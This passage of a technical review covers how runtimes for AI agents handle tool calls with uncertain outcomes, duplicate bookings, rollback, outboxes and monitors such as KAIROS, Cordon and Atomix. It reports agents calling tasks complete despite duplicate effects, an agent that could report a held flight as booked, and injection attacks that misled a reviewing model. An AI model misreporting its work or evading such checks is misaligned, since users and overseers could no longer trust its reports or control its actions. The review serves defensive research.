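The provider knows its own terms and has to describe them only once for all agents. Perera and colleagues propose an addition to MCP that lets a provider name the tool that compensates for another, such as "cancel_flight" for "book_flight". The name alone isn't enough for the trip, because the refund depends on the fare. RAC would call "cancel_flight" and, once it received a confirmation, mark the 900-euro purchase as compensated, whatever the refund. The provider would also need to state the refund amount and cancellation deadline with each booking.

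A model can identify a tool's compensation when nobody has specified it. On seven problems, RAC succeeded in all 21 runs whether a model or a person had matched the tools to their compensations. But every system's tools already included the compensations, so finding the right one was probably easy.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues justify this with the example of a print command, which can't be undone but shouldn't cause an error. The confirmation email can't be unsent either, so RAC could skip it and still report a complete rollback. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user decide in such cases, or having a model judge whether the tool has side effects. Before deployment, a developer could also have the model propose a compensation for every tool and then correct the list.

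## Retrying and recovering when a call's outcome is unknown

Suppose the agent pays 700 euros for the hotel. The hotel takes the payment and books the room, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives, so the runtime gets only a timeout. It would get the same timeout if the request had never reached the hotel, or if the hotel were still processing it.

In the model of Trofimov and Novikov, which separates what happened from what the runtime observed, the outcome is now "unknown". The runtime has to choose its next step anyway, and each choice can go wrong:

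| Next step | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Duplicate effect: two rooms for 1,400 euros | Correct |
| Assume success and finish the task | Correct | Missing effect: the travellers arrive and have no room |
| Issue a refund | The refund offsets the payment | Orphaned compensation: a refund of 700 euros that nobody paid |
| Abandon the task without a refund | Residue: an unwanted room stays booked | Correct |

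Trofimov and Novikov count a refund as an error if the runtime issued it without evidence that the payment had gone through, even if it turns out that the payment had. Their term "missing effect" doesn't cover a required hotel booking that the agent never attempted, which is a planning mistake.

In a distributed database, the same uncertainty is temporary because the participants run a recovery protocol that settles the outcome. A hotel's booking service runs no such protocol with the agent, so the agent can't learn the outcome unless the hotel offers a way to check it.

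### Why waiting doesn't settle the outcome

Waiting causes none of these errors, but in the meantime the agent can't confirm the trip or safely book another room, and the deadline for free cancellation gets closer. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that if a tool can't establish one authoritative outcome, no protocol can both finish the workflow after an ambiguous call and rule out all four errors. They derive this from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

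Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves a narrower result about runtimes that look for the effect and retry if they don't find it. The proof compares two cases. In one, the network loses the booking request. In the other, the request arrives late, at a time δ after the timeout. Suppose the runtime always completes the booking within time *T* when the request is lost, which it can only do by sending the request again. When the request is merely late, the runtime sees exactly the same thing until the booking appears in the hotel's records, which may lag by a time λ. If

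δ > *T* + λ,

the runtime will send the request again in this case too, and the hotel will book two rooms.

Waiting works if the provider guarantees a maximum processing time Δ. The runtime can wait for Δ + λ, look for the booking, and retry only if it isn't there. Li tested this in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that include billing, email and software deployment. When every late request took 90 seconds, 43 per cent of runs with a 60-second wait completed the task without duplicates, compared with 99 per cent of runs with a 120-second wait. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, the figure was 67 per cent with a five-minute wait and 84 per cent with a one-hour wait. Few providers publish a maximum, so the runtime's wait is usually a guess.

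### What the tool can provide

The most complete remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the runtime sends with the booking request. The hotel carries out only one request per key and answers any repeat with the original reply. The runtime can therefore resend the request until it gets an answer. If the original arrives late, the hotel won't make a second booking, because both requests carry the same key. The hotel has to store each key for as long as a repeat might still arrive. It also needs a rule for requests that reuse a key with different details. Li's billing service rejects them, following the payment company Stripe.

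The agent has to send the idempotency key with its first attempt. In Li's tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key, and 68 per cent led to duplicates. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates.

If the tool doesn't accept idempotency keys, the runtime can check whether the effect exists before it retries. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that does this. Its check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the call only if the result is false. A developer has to define success for each action. For an invoice, checking that a record exists isn't enough, because an interrupted write can leave a record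 without the right amount.

In 300 runs with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, the agent with the wrapper produced fewer duplicates than the agent without it and completed about as many tasks. But the prompt told the agent without the wrapper to retry without checking, so the gain would probably be smaller for an agent that already checks.

A status query also has to return current information. Email search, for example, may not show a message that the agent sent a minute ago. Li found that when a reply was lost and the agent checked before retrying, duplicates occurred in 0.8 per cent of cases if the tool showed new effects at once, and in 13.4 per cent if it showed them late. Outdated information can be worse than none. Across several kinds of fault, the six strongest models duplicated 31 per cent of the writes that they could check only after a delay, but 13 per cent of those they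 couldn't check at all, for which they usually asked a human operator.

A tool can also offer a durable acknowledgement, a stored result that the runtime can fetch later, even after a crash. MCP has an experimental version of this called tasks, in which the server returns a handle that the client uses to ask for the final status. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the network can lose the handle too, which leaves the runtime unsure whether the server started the task. If the tool allows it, the runtime can avoid this by choosing the handle itself and sending it with the request.

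To abandon a task safely, the runtime needs a compensation that first checks whether the call took effect. A hotel's cancellation service, for example, would look up the payment and refund it only if it existed, so the runtime could request the refund without knowing whether the booking succeeded. This fails if the cancellation arrives before the booking, because the hotel finds nothing to cancel and then books the room. To prevent that, the hotel would have to remember the cancellation and refuse the booking when it arrives.

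### How current models handle unknown outcomes

Li gave nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tasks such as billing several customers and announcing a software release. When a call succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models did so in 18 per cent of runs.

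Checking whether a call had taken effect did not reliably prevent duplicates when the original request arrived late. In these runs, the six strongest models caused duplicates 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Some agents first waited for the tool's documented display delay, counted from the error, but that delay does not predict when a late request will arrive. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then retried caused a duplicate.

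Some duplicates occur without any error the agent could react to. When the network delivered a single request twice, even the strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74 per cent of runs. Only a key sent in advance prevents this, and most of Li's simulated tools didn't accept one. In a version where every such tool accepted one, agents attached a key in 98 per cent of runs without further help, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent.

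These results depend partly on the instructions. Every task ended with a sentence asking the model to carry out each action exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that an immediate check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout. If the software running beneath a model does this, it can undo the benefit of the model being careful. When Li added automatic resending to the runtime, the share of runs that completed the task without duplicates fell from 72 to 50 per cent, because the runtime sent the second request before the model had seen the error. A runtime should therefore resend automatically only if the call has an idempotency key or is harmless to repeat.

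The agent may not tell the user about a duplicate. In 90 per cent of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported the task as completed. The runtime can record each unknown outcome itself and show it to the user with the agent's report.

### When the model rewords a request

A key protects against duplicates only if the retry carries the same one. Developers often compute the key from the request. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use

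*k* = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period),

where the hash function turns its inputs into a short code. An ordinary program that restarts will usually send the same contents again. A language model may not. If it first wrote "Your trip is confirmed" and after a restart writes "Your trip has been confirmed", the contents differ, so the key differs, and the travellers get two emails. The key also changes if the restarted agent computes it in a later time period.

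The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent might make two identical calls because two travellers each need a 50-euro taxi voucher. Both calls get the same key, so the provider treats the second as a repeat and issues only one voucher.

Li suggests that the runtime assign one key to each intended action and replace any key that the model supplies on a retry. The runtime would have to save the key before it sends the first request, or a crash could erase it. After a restart, it would also have to recognise that a reworded request belongs to an action it has already tried.

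### A restored agent in an unrestored world

This is hardest after a rollback, because the agent itself no longer remembers the earlier call. *Safe to Resume?* describes the agent system as a set of parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the files and the running programs. A checkpoint usually covers only some of them. After a rollback at time *t*ᵣ to a checkpoint from time *t*₀, the agent continues from a combination of three states:

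(*S*(*t*₀), ρ, *W*(*t*ᵣ)).

*S*(*t*₀) is the restored part, ρ is the state of the other parts, and *W*(*t*ᵣ) is the current state of the outside world. These states may never have existed together before.

Restoring a checkpoint can erase an outcome the agent already knew. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint, books the hotel, receives a booking reference and then crashes. The restored agent has no record of the booking, so it books a second room. It also no longer has the first reference, so it may not cancel the first room before the free cancellation period ends.

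Agent frameworks differ in whether they repeat completed work when they resume. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks without using a language model. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a pause for human approval, but it did after a crash. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a checkpoint won't rerun completed work, but in Khan's tests completed steps with external effects ran again. The guidance for LlamaIndex Workflows is that developers should make earlier work safe to repeat. A developer who moves a booking agent from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate bookings without any warning.

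Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what happens when the model also changes the request. Their agent made transfers through a simulated bank that recognised repeats by a reference number. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent generated a new number afterwards and the bank accepted the repeat as a new transfer. This happened in none of the ten trials without a restore. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent such changes, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still alter its output.

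Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the part that rolls back. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient:

- If the purpose is the same, ACRFence returns the recorded reply and doesn't run the call.
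- If the purpose has changed, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier one, and lets it continue only if it explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

With this log, the restored agent would get its original hotel reference back. However, Zheng and colleagues haven't implemented ACRFence and acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call. If the original reply never arrived, the log has nothing to return, so the runtime still needs the tool to support a key or a status query.

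### UndoBench: recovery before, during and after a change

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from such faults. It paired each run that contained a fault with a run of the same task without one, to separate agents that failed to recover from agents that couldn't do the task anyway. In every faulted run, the change went through but the acknowledgement was lost. The main study comprised 2,880 pairs across 12 workflows held out from development, in areas such as payments, messaging and databases. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are small and old.

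The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the runs without a fault. Where they had succeeded without a fault, they recovered from one in only 46.7 per cent of cases. The researchers compared three methods, and later repeated the tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2:

| Method | Recovered, Llama models | Runs with duplicates, Llama models | Recovered, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% | 21.5% |
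| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| Keep a local journal of calls | 43.9% | 51.7% | 21.9% |

The journal helped little because it had no access to the remote system. It could show that the agent had sent a request but not whether the change had happened, so the method mostly retried the request.

Keys had a modest effect because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that supported them. In those three, every run recovered without a duplicate. Three others were safe to repeat for different reasons. Git, for example, won't create the same release tag twice. Of the remaining six, five produced a duplicate in every run with keys. With only 12 workflows, the overall advantage of keys wasn't statistically significant.

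The newer models recovered less often than the small ones. This is consistent with Li's finding that strong models check before they retry, because the methods in UndoBench largely prescribed how the models retried. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, the newer models recovered in 97.2 per cent of cases, with no duplicates in 960 runs. Most of the remaining failures came from invalid model responses before the first tool call.

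In further tests with the newer models, the researchers varied the time of the fault and added a method that checks before retrying. They could produce all three kinds of fault in four workflows. The first three columns of figures show recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change | Runs with duplicates, fault during the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
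| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% | 82.5% |
| Retry with keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% | 81.6% |
| Local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% | 82.5% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% | 54.4% |

If a fault occurs before the change, there is nothing to duplicate, and a simple retry works as well as any other method. A fault during the change leaves the work half done, which a key for each call can't repair. Checking helped in only one of the four workflows, where the agent had to start a new version of a cloud service and direct traffic to it. The check found that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to redirect the traffic. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command had left a lock file behind, and the method had no way to remove it. In a storage workflow, the status query didn't show which parts of a file had already been uploaded, so the agent uploaded them again.

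The scores for checking after a completed change need some caution. In a separate test on all 12 workflows, the method recovered in every run that counted. But in seven workflows it couldn't determine whether the change had happened, so it didn't repeat the call, and the benchmark counted this as a recovery. Not repeating the call was always right in that test because the change had always gone through. A runtime that has lost contact with a hotel can't assume that its request arrived, and if the request didn't arrive, the travellers will have no room unless the runtime repeats the call.

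## Holding outgoing calls until the task has been checked

A runtime can hold outgoing calls in a store called an outbox until the agent has finished and a person or program has checked the whole task. This postpones the problems of retries and refunds, because the outcome of a call can't be uncertain until the runtime sends it.

### How an outbox works

When the agent asks to send the travellers their confirmation email, a runtime with an outbox takes these steps:

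1. It saves the call to disk with the recipients, the text and an idempotency key, and marks it as staged.
2. It gives the agent a stand-in reply, for example that the email is queued.
3. It lets the agent continue with the rest of the task.
4. At commit, it sends the email and records the mail service's real reply. At abort, it deletes the entry, and the travellers receive nothing.

*Mnemosyne* (2026), a system that checks and repairs workflows written by AI, stages a trip notification in this way under the key "notify_trip17_repair_once". It treats the entry only as an intention and records the notification as a fact once it observes the provider's result.

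Ordinary business software also uses outboxes. A program saves an order and the message announcing it in one database transaction, then sends the message after the commit. A crash during sending can still leave it unclear whether the message was sent, and the program may then send it again, so the receiver has to recognise duplicates, as *VirtualSet* (2026) notes.

The email tool also needs to be labeled correctly. If a developer labels it as reversible, Atomix will send the email at once. In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, Atomix released all 500 valid irreversible sends and none of 500 invalid ones, but this result applies to calls that the adapter has classified correctly.

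### Which calls can wait

Holding the email is easy because the agent doesn't need the reply. If the agent asks for hotel prices, a stand-in reply is useless. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, sort effects according to what the agent needs next. KAIROS, published in October 2026, runs an agent in a virtual machine and inspects the file changes and network requests that leave it. It handles three kinds of effect differently:

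| Kind of effect | What KAIROS does if its rules don't settle the matter | In the prototype | In the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stageable: a change to stored state | Applies it to a copy that only the agent can see | Writing or deleting a file in the working folder | The itinerary file |
| Stallable: a request whose reply can wait | Holds the request and returns a stand-in reply | Requests that change something on a server | The confirmation email |
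| Blocking: a request whose reply the agent needs | Decides before sending the request | Requests that fetch content | A search for hotel prices |

A request to fetch a page can carry private data in its web address. KAIROS therefore has to decide whether to allow the request, and delaying that decision would stop the agent.

The two bookings don't fit this scheme well. Both change something on a server, so the prototype would treat them as stallable. But the agent needs the airline's ticket number for the itinerary and confirmation that the hotel had a room. If the runtime treats the flight as blocking instead, the agent gets the airline's actual response, but the runtime has to approve or reject a 900-euro purchase before the hotel's price is known.

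### When the agent reasons from a stand-in reply

Suppose the runtime holds the flight purchase and returns a "queued" status to the agent. The agent adds the flight to the itinerary, orders an airport transfer and writes the confirmation email. If the runtime then rejects the purchase, the itinerary, transfer and email are all wrong because they depend on a flight that was never bought.

KAIROS handles this by grouping the effects that follow a held call into a "speculative scope", which it commits or discards as a unit. It must do one or the other before it releases anything derived from a stand-in reply. In the trip example, discarding the flight would also discard the changed itinerary, the transfer and the email.

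A runtime that discards too little can leave what Trofimov and Novikov call "contaminated speculation", a committed effect that depends on work the runtime has dropped. In their example, one branch of a task reserves a room and another sends invitations that name it. The runtime keeps the second branch and drops the first, so the guests are invited to a room that nobody has reserved. To prevent this, the runtime has to track that the invitations depend on the reservation.

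The agent's memory is harder to correct. KAIROS works with closed agents whose conversation it can't edit, so the stand-in reply stays in the conversation after a refusal. KAIROS sends the agent a notice listing the withheld effects and instructing it to continue with the rest of the task. KAIROS also doesn't hold the agent's messages to the user, so the agent could report the flight as booked while the purchase is still on hold.

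Holding several effects seems to make this worse. Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on open-ended tasks in which some of the content was meant to mislead the agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their usual success, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. The researchers attribute the loss to later steps that needed the held effects.

The prototype can also keep only one speculative scope open at a time. If it is holding the flight purchase when the agent tries to book the hotel, it must first decide whether to let the flight purchase through. It therefore can't hold both bookings and compare their total with the budget.

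### How Cordon checks a whole task

Cordon, which researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions presented in June 2026, postpones the decision until the whole task is ready for checking. It works as follows:

1. **Interception.** Cordon receives each tool call before the tool runs and adds it to a transaction for the current task. If a tool can't describe what it touches, Cordon blocks it or records that the call is outside its control.
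2. **Shadow state.** Cordon applies file changes to a private version of the workspace, with much the same effect as copy-on-write.
3. **Outbox.** Messages and other external effects wait in the outbox. Each entry records the destination, the contents, the permission behind the call, an idempotency key and whether Cordon has released it.
4. **Lineage.** Cordon gives every tool result an identifier. When a later call uses that result, Cordon records a link between them.
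5. **Validation.** Cordon checks the links, permissions, file changes and waiting effects together.
6. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the effects.

*Cordon* states the commit condition as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

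A task may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse its writes and deletions. The constraints are the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the system's current policy. If the user cuts the trip's budget to 1,400 euros while the bookings are waiting, the task must fit the new budget.

The formula does not define what makes a task valid. Cordon has nine rules for this, including rules on where secret information may go and how far an approval extends. None covers spending, so a developer would have to add the 1,500-euro budget as a policy.

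The main example in *Cordon* is an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, a kind of password for programs. It then summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Checking each call separately finds nothing unusual, because investigators have to read logs and the engineers expect a message. But Cordon has recorded the path from the log through the summary to the message, and it stops the message if the Slack channel isn't cleared for secrets.

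Cordon can do this even if the summary alters the key so much that a text search would miss it. But a summary that reads only "the database timed out at 3 a.m." also comes from the log, so Cordon would presumably stop that too unless someone approved it. Hempel and colleagues warn that if every action inherits the label of everything the agent has read, nearly all actions will need a decision after the first untrusted document. They also call tracking individual values through a language model an open problem. If the agent writes the message from its memory of the log, the runtime has to assume the two are linked or risk missing a link.

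Separate tests suggest that it is worth recording which files an agent derives from which sources. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that also tracks these links. It detected 86.2 per cent of violations that became apparent only across several steps, compared with 60.0 per cent without the links.

### What Cordon's tests measured

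The researchers ran an agent on 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without Cordon, the agent committed a violation in all 45. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 in time, detected another five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

The 45 workflows combine nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk. The researchers built them from patterns in existing benchmarks and represented the defences with "strategy adapters" instead of running each as a full product. The total of 14 is the sum across all nine categories, not the score of any one defence, and several defences working together might have stopped more.

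Such tests define violations by the same nine rules that Cordon enforces. The perfect score therefore shows that Cordon can apply its rules before commit, but it gives little evidence of how Cordon handles risks that the rules leave out, such as overspending on the trip. The 45 workflows also have no harmless counterparts, so they don't show how often Cordon stops legitimate work. The researchers tested ordinary tasks separately. On part of τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0 per cent with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it was 100 per cent in both cases. These results suggest that Cordon rarely interferes with tasks of this kind.

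In a separate test of failed file changes, Cordon's median rollback time was 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work correctly in all 15 trials. Git's reset and clean commands took 21.74 milliseconds and failed in three trials because they don't restore changed file permissions. The whole recovery, including the failed step and a check afterwards, took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 111 with Git. Cordon's rollback is fast partly because it does much of its record-keeping before anything fails.

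Cordon also seemed to save time on the 45 risky workflows. With the waits for approval excluded, tasks were 24.6 to 27.9 per cent shorter than without Cordon. The next table includes those waits:

| Mode | Average task time (seconds) | Model calls, all workflows | Tokens, all workflows (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 | 162 | 1.89 |
| Cordon, approving risky actions | 31.35 | 119 | 1.36 |
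| Cordon, rejecting risky actions | 23.64 | 125 | 1.42 |
| Cordon, mixed decisions | 31.12 | 127 | 1.45 |

The researchers attribute the savings to Cordon stopping unsafe runs early, before the agent makes more model calls. This is plausible for rejected actions, but the mode that approved them used the fewest calls. Staging may also shorten a run, because a stand-in reply arrives immediately and gives the agent little to react to.

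Neither explanation gives a reason to expect faster work on ordinary tasks. A harmless task has no unsafe part to cut short, and Cordon's own processing took 22 to 23 per cent of the measured time, so staging would probably slow such a task somewhat.

### The tool interface and the machine boundary

Cordon receives the tool's name and arguments at the tool interface, while KAIROS receives file operations and network requests at the boundary of the virtual machine.

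When an agent cancels a hotel booking, a runtime at the tool interface receives a call to "cancel_hotel" with a booking reference, and an adapter can add that cancellation is free until midnight. A runtime at the machine boundary receives a request to the hotel's web address with some data attached. Hempel and colleagues call this loss of meaning a "semantic gap". Rules at the machine boundary can refer to addresses, file paths and the values in a request, but not to the purpose of a particular tool or argument.

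If the agent writes a script that cancels the hotel booking, a runtime at the tool interface may receive only a request to run the script. KAIROS receives the same network request whether a tool or a script sent it. It needs no changes to the agent, and it can miss only effects that bypass the boundary.

Cordon partly closes this gap by running commands in a sandbox. It turns a command's file changes into staged writes and blocks network access unless it is requested in the tool's declaration. Hempel and colleagues regard the two positions as complementary. A runtime could use adapters to interpret calls and a machine boundary to hold whatever the adapters don't cover.

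KAIROS holds file changes in an overlay file system and sends network traffic through a proxy that can decrypt and delay requests. Excluding the time a held request spends waiting, this adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and about 1.2 milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply. KAIROS also has a language model decide on some effects, which raised token use by 17.7 per cent on ordinary tasks.

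Deferring decisions made a large difference to how much work the agent could finish. Hempel and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking and travel tools:

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 82.7% |
| KAIROS with deferral | 85.1% |
| Strict version, which refuses whatever the rules don't clear | 42.7% |

The strict version was about as good at stopping misleading content from steering the agent, so its extra refusals did not measurably improve safety. KAIROS's small lead over the unprotected agent means little because the researchers ran each setting only once.

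It is less clear how much of the gain over strict refusal comes from holding calls, because the strict version removed both the holding mechanism and the model that decides on deferred effects. A model that decided on each such call immediately might have recovered some of the lost tasks without holding any calls.

AgentDojo's tools also exist only inside the test program, so there was no machine boundary for KAIROS to monitor. The researchers instead connected KAIROS to the named tool calls and specified which tools were reversible and which argument contained the destination. The 85.1 per cent was measured at this tool interface, while the delays in milliseconds were measured on a real virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues say that testing the boundary itself requires a benchmark whose actions have real effects on a system.

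### Rules, models and people as reviewers

Someone or something has to decide whether to release the held calls. Rules take the least compute. KAIROS blocks any effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient of an email, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the rules released 83 per cent of effects without using a model.

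Persuasive text can't change a fixed rule, but the rule can still produce errors. KAIROS compares values as text, ignoring capital letters and spaces. If the agent writes a trusted date in a different format, the comparison fails and KAIROS defers a legitimate call. KAIROS can also accept a value from an untrusted source because the same value appears in a trusted one.

Rules can check the result of a call as well as the request. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a runtime that keeps a database transaction open while it compares the actual changes with an approved list. In the paper's example, the agent marks an invoice as paid, and the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The call returns success, but EffectMatch finds the extra change and rolls back both changes. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct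 run and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault. However, someone has to specify the right result in advance, which is easier for an invoice than for an email the agent has yet to write.

Users can also write rules, but these may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

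The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the seven actions than individual approval did, and 14.5 points fewer than the model did. In 114 of 140 cases, people had set the rule to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the task. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules.

A model can take the purpose of the task into account. In the ordinary AgentDojo runs, the model in KAIROS wrongly refused only one effect. But it has to read the untrusted content behind a held call, and that content can mislead it. In a harder test, where the attacks were adapted to the defence, 8.8 per cent of them succeeded. They succeeded in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. KAIROS limits the damage by not letting the model release anything that a rule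 forbids and by treating an unreadable answer from the model as a refusal.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a model with human reviewers. During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each received one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

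The figures come from a company promoting its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. In Yan's study, by contrast, people who approved each action did slightly better than the model. They had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. People may judge a short series of prompts reasonably well and still miss one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Anthropic's classifier also missed one command in nine. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that it may block harmless actions and, when the user's intent is unclear, allow risky ones.

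*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems and found that most ask people to approve single commands or calls. People make this kind of decision badly. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), prompts show the command but not its effect on files, and some users approve everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic's users approve 97 per cent of individual requests but reject 39 per cent of plans. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully.

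An outbox lets the runtime ask once about the whole task. The quality of the decision then depends on what the reviewer sees. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
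| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the estimated difference of 7.9 points could be zero. When violations depended on a chain of steps, reviewers did equally badly with the last two screens, approving seven of 30 unsafe requests on each.

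The better screens take about twice as long to read as the short description. Each approval in Cordon's tests involves a wait of only about 12 seconds, so careful human review could add more time than those tests suggest.

For the trip, the screen could show the user's budget of 1,500 euros next to the waiting flight, hotel and email, and show that releasing them would cost 1,600 euros. The user could then choose a cheaper room, a different flight or a larger budget.

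## Deciding when a group of calls may become final

A runtime can release a single held email after checking only that email. When several calls belong together, or several agents work at the same time, it also has to determine which effects must become final together. In the trip example, the flight and the hotel are each acceptable but their total exceeds the budget, so the runtime has to accept or reject the two bookings as a group.

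Before making a group of calls final, the runtime must also be certain that no earlier conflicting work will still arrive. Suppose one agent is cancelling a hotel booking while another is moving it to a later date. If the second agent finishes first and the runtime emails the guests their new date, the cancellation may still arrive a moment later. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes software for agents that share data, gives a similar case in which two agents read the same data, each prepares a valid change, and one change silently overwrites the other.

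Locking the booking during each call doesn't prevent this, because both agents read it, plan without holding a lock, and then write. Locking it for the whole task is safe, but other agents have to wait while a model runs. A saga can cancel bookings, but it can't show whether conflicting work is still to come.

### How Atomix commits a transaction

Atomix, whose effect classes appear in the first section, groups calls that must become final together into a transaction, and the developer chooses its size. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest piece of work that has to satisfy one shared condition. This is usually a phase in which the agent reads, plans and writes, not a single call or an entire long workflow.

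A transaction goes through these steps:

1. **Epoch.** Atomix numbers the work in order. These numbers are called epochs, and later work gets a higher one.
2. **Scopes.** The adapter names the resources that each call reads or may change, such as "hotel booking 17". Atomix notes the version of each resource when the transaction first reads it.
3. **Effects.** Atomix runs or holds each call according to its effect class, and records the effect with an idempotency key and any compensation.
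4. **Seal.** Once every call has returned, the orchestrator, the program that schedules the agents' work, seals the transaction. If a further read or effect turns up after that, Atomix aborts.
5. **Frontier check.** Each resource has a frontier, a number that shows how far earlier work on it has finished. The orchestrator may raise a frontier to *e* only when every transaction with an epoch below *e* that touches the resource has committed or aborted.
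6. **Final checks.** Atomix confirms that the versions it noted are still current, and then runs any check the developer has supplied.
7. **Commit or abort.** Atomix settles each effect as its class prescribes. At abort, it runs the compensations in reverse order.

The frontier check follows one rule. A transaction *T* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* in *R*(*T*),

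where *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among its reads and effects, and *R*(*T*) contains everything it read or changed. The seal has to come first because *R*(*T*) could otherwise grow after the check. A transaction might pass for the hotel and then add a taxi booking on which another agent is still working.

The rule also depends on the names of the resources. A change to a folder conflicts with a change to a file inside it, even though their names differ. In a test with 28 conflicts, many of this kind, Atomix found all of them, while a plain comparison of names missed 12. If an adapter can't determine in advance which resource a call will touch, it can name a broader one, which is safe but makes more transactions wait.

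### Two agents and one booking

Suppose a travel company keeps the hotel booking in its own database, and Atomix holds changes to the booking until commit. Agent A has epoch 5 and tries to cancel the booking. Agent B has epoch 6 and tries to move it to a later date. All work before epoch 5 has finished.

| Event | Frontier | Version of the booking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B read the booking | 5 | 3 | Atomix notes version 3 for both |
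| B finishes first and asks to commit | 5 | 3 | 5 is less than 6, so B waits |
| A asks to commit | 5 | 3, then 4 | 5 is enough and version 3 is current, so the cancellation becomes final |
| The orchestrator raises the frontier | 6 | 4 | B passes the frontier check, but it read version 3, so it aborts |
| B tries again | 6 | 4 | B reads that the booking no longer exists and can drop its change |

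The version check alone would also have kept the database consistent. B would have committed first, and A would have had to start again from the new date. The frontier matters when B's transaction also emails the guests. With only a version check, the email would go out before A's second attempt cancelled the stay. The frontier makes the email wait for A, and B's abort then discards it.

This protection requires the orchestrator to raise frontiers at the right time. Work was committed out of order in all 200 trials where it raised them too early, and every transaction stayed blocked in another 200 trials where it never raised them. An agent that hangs can also block transactions until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

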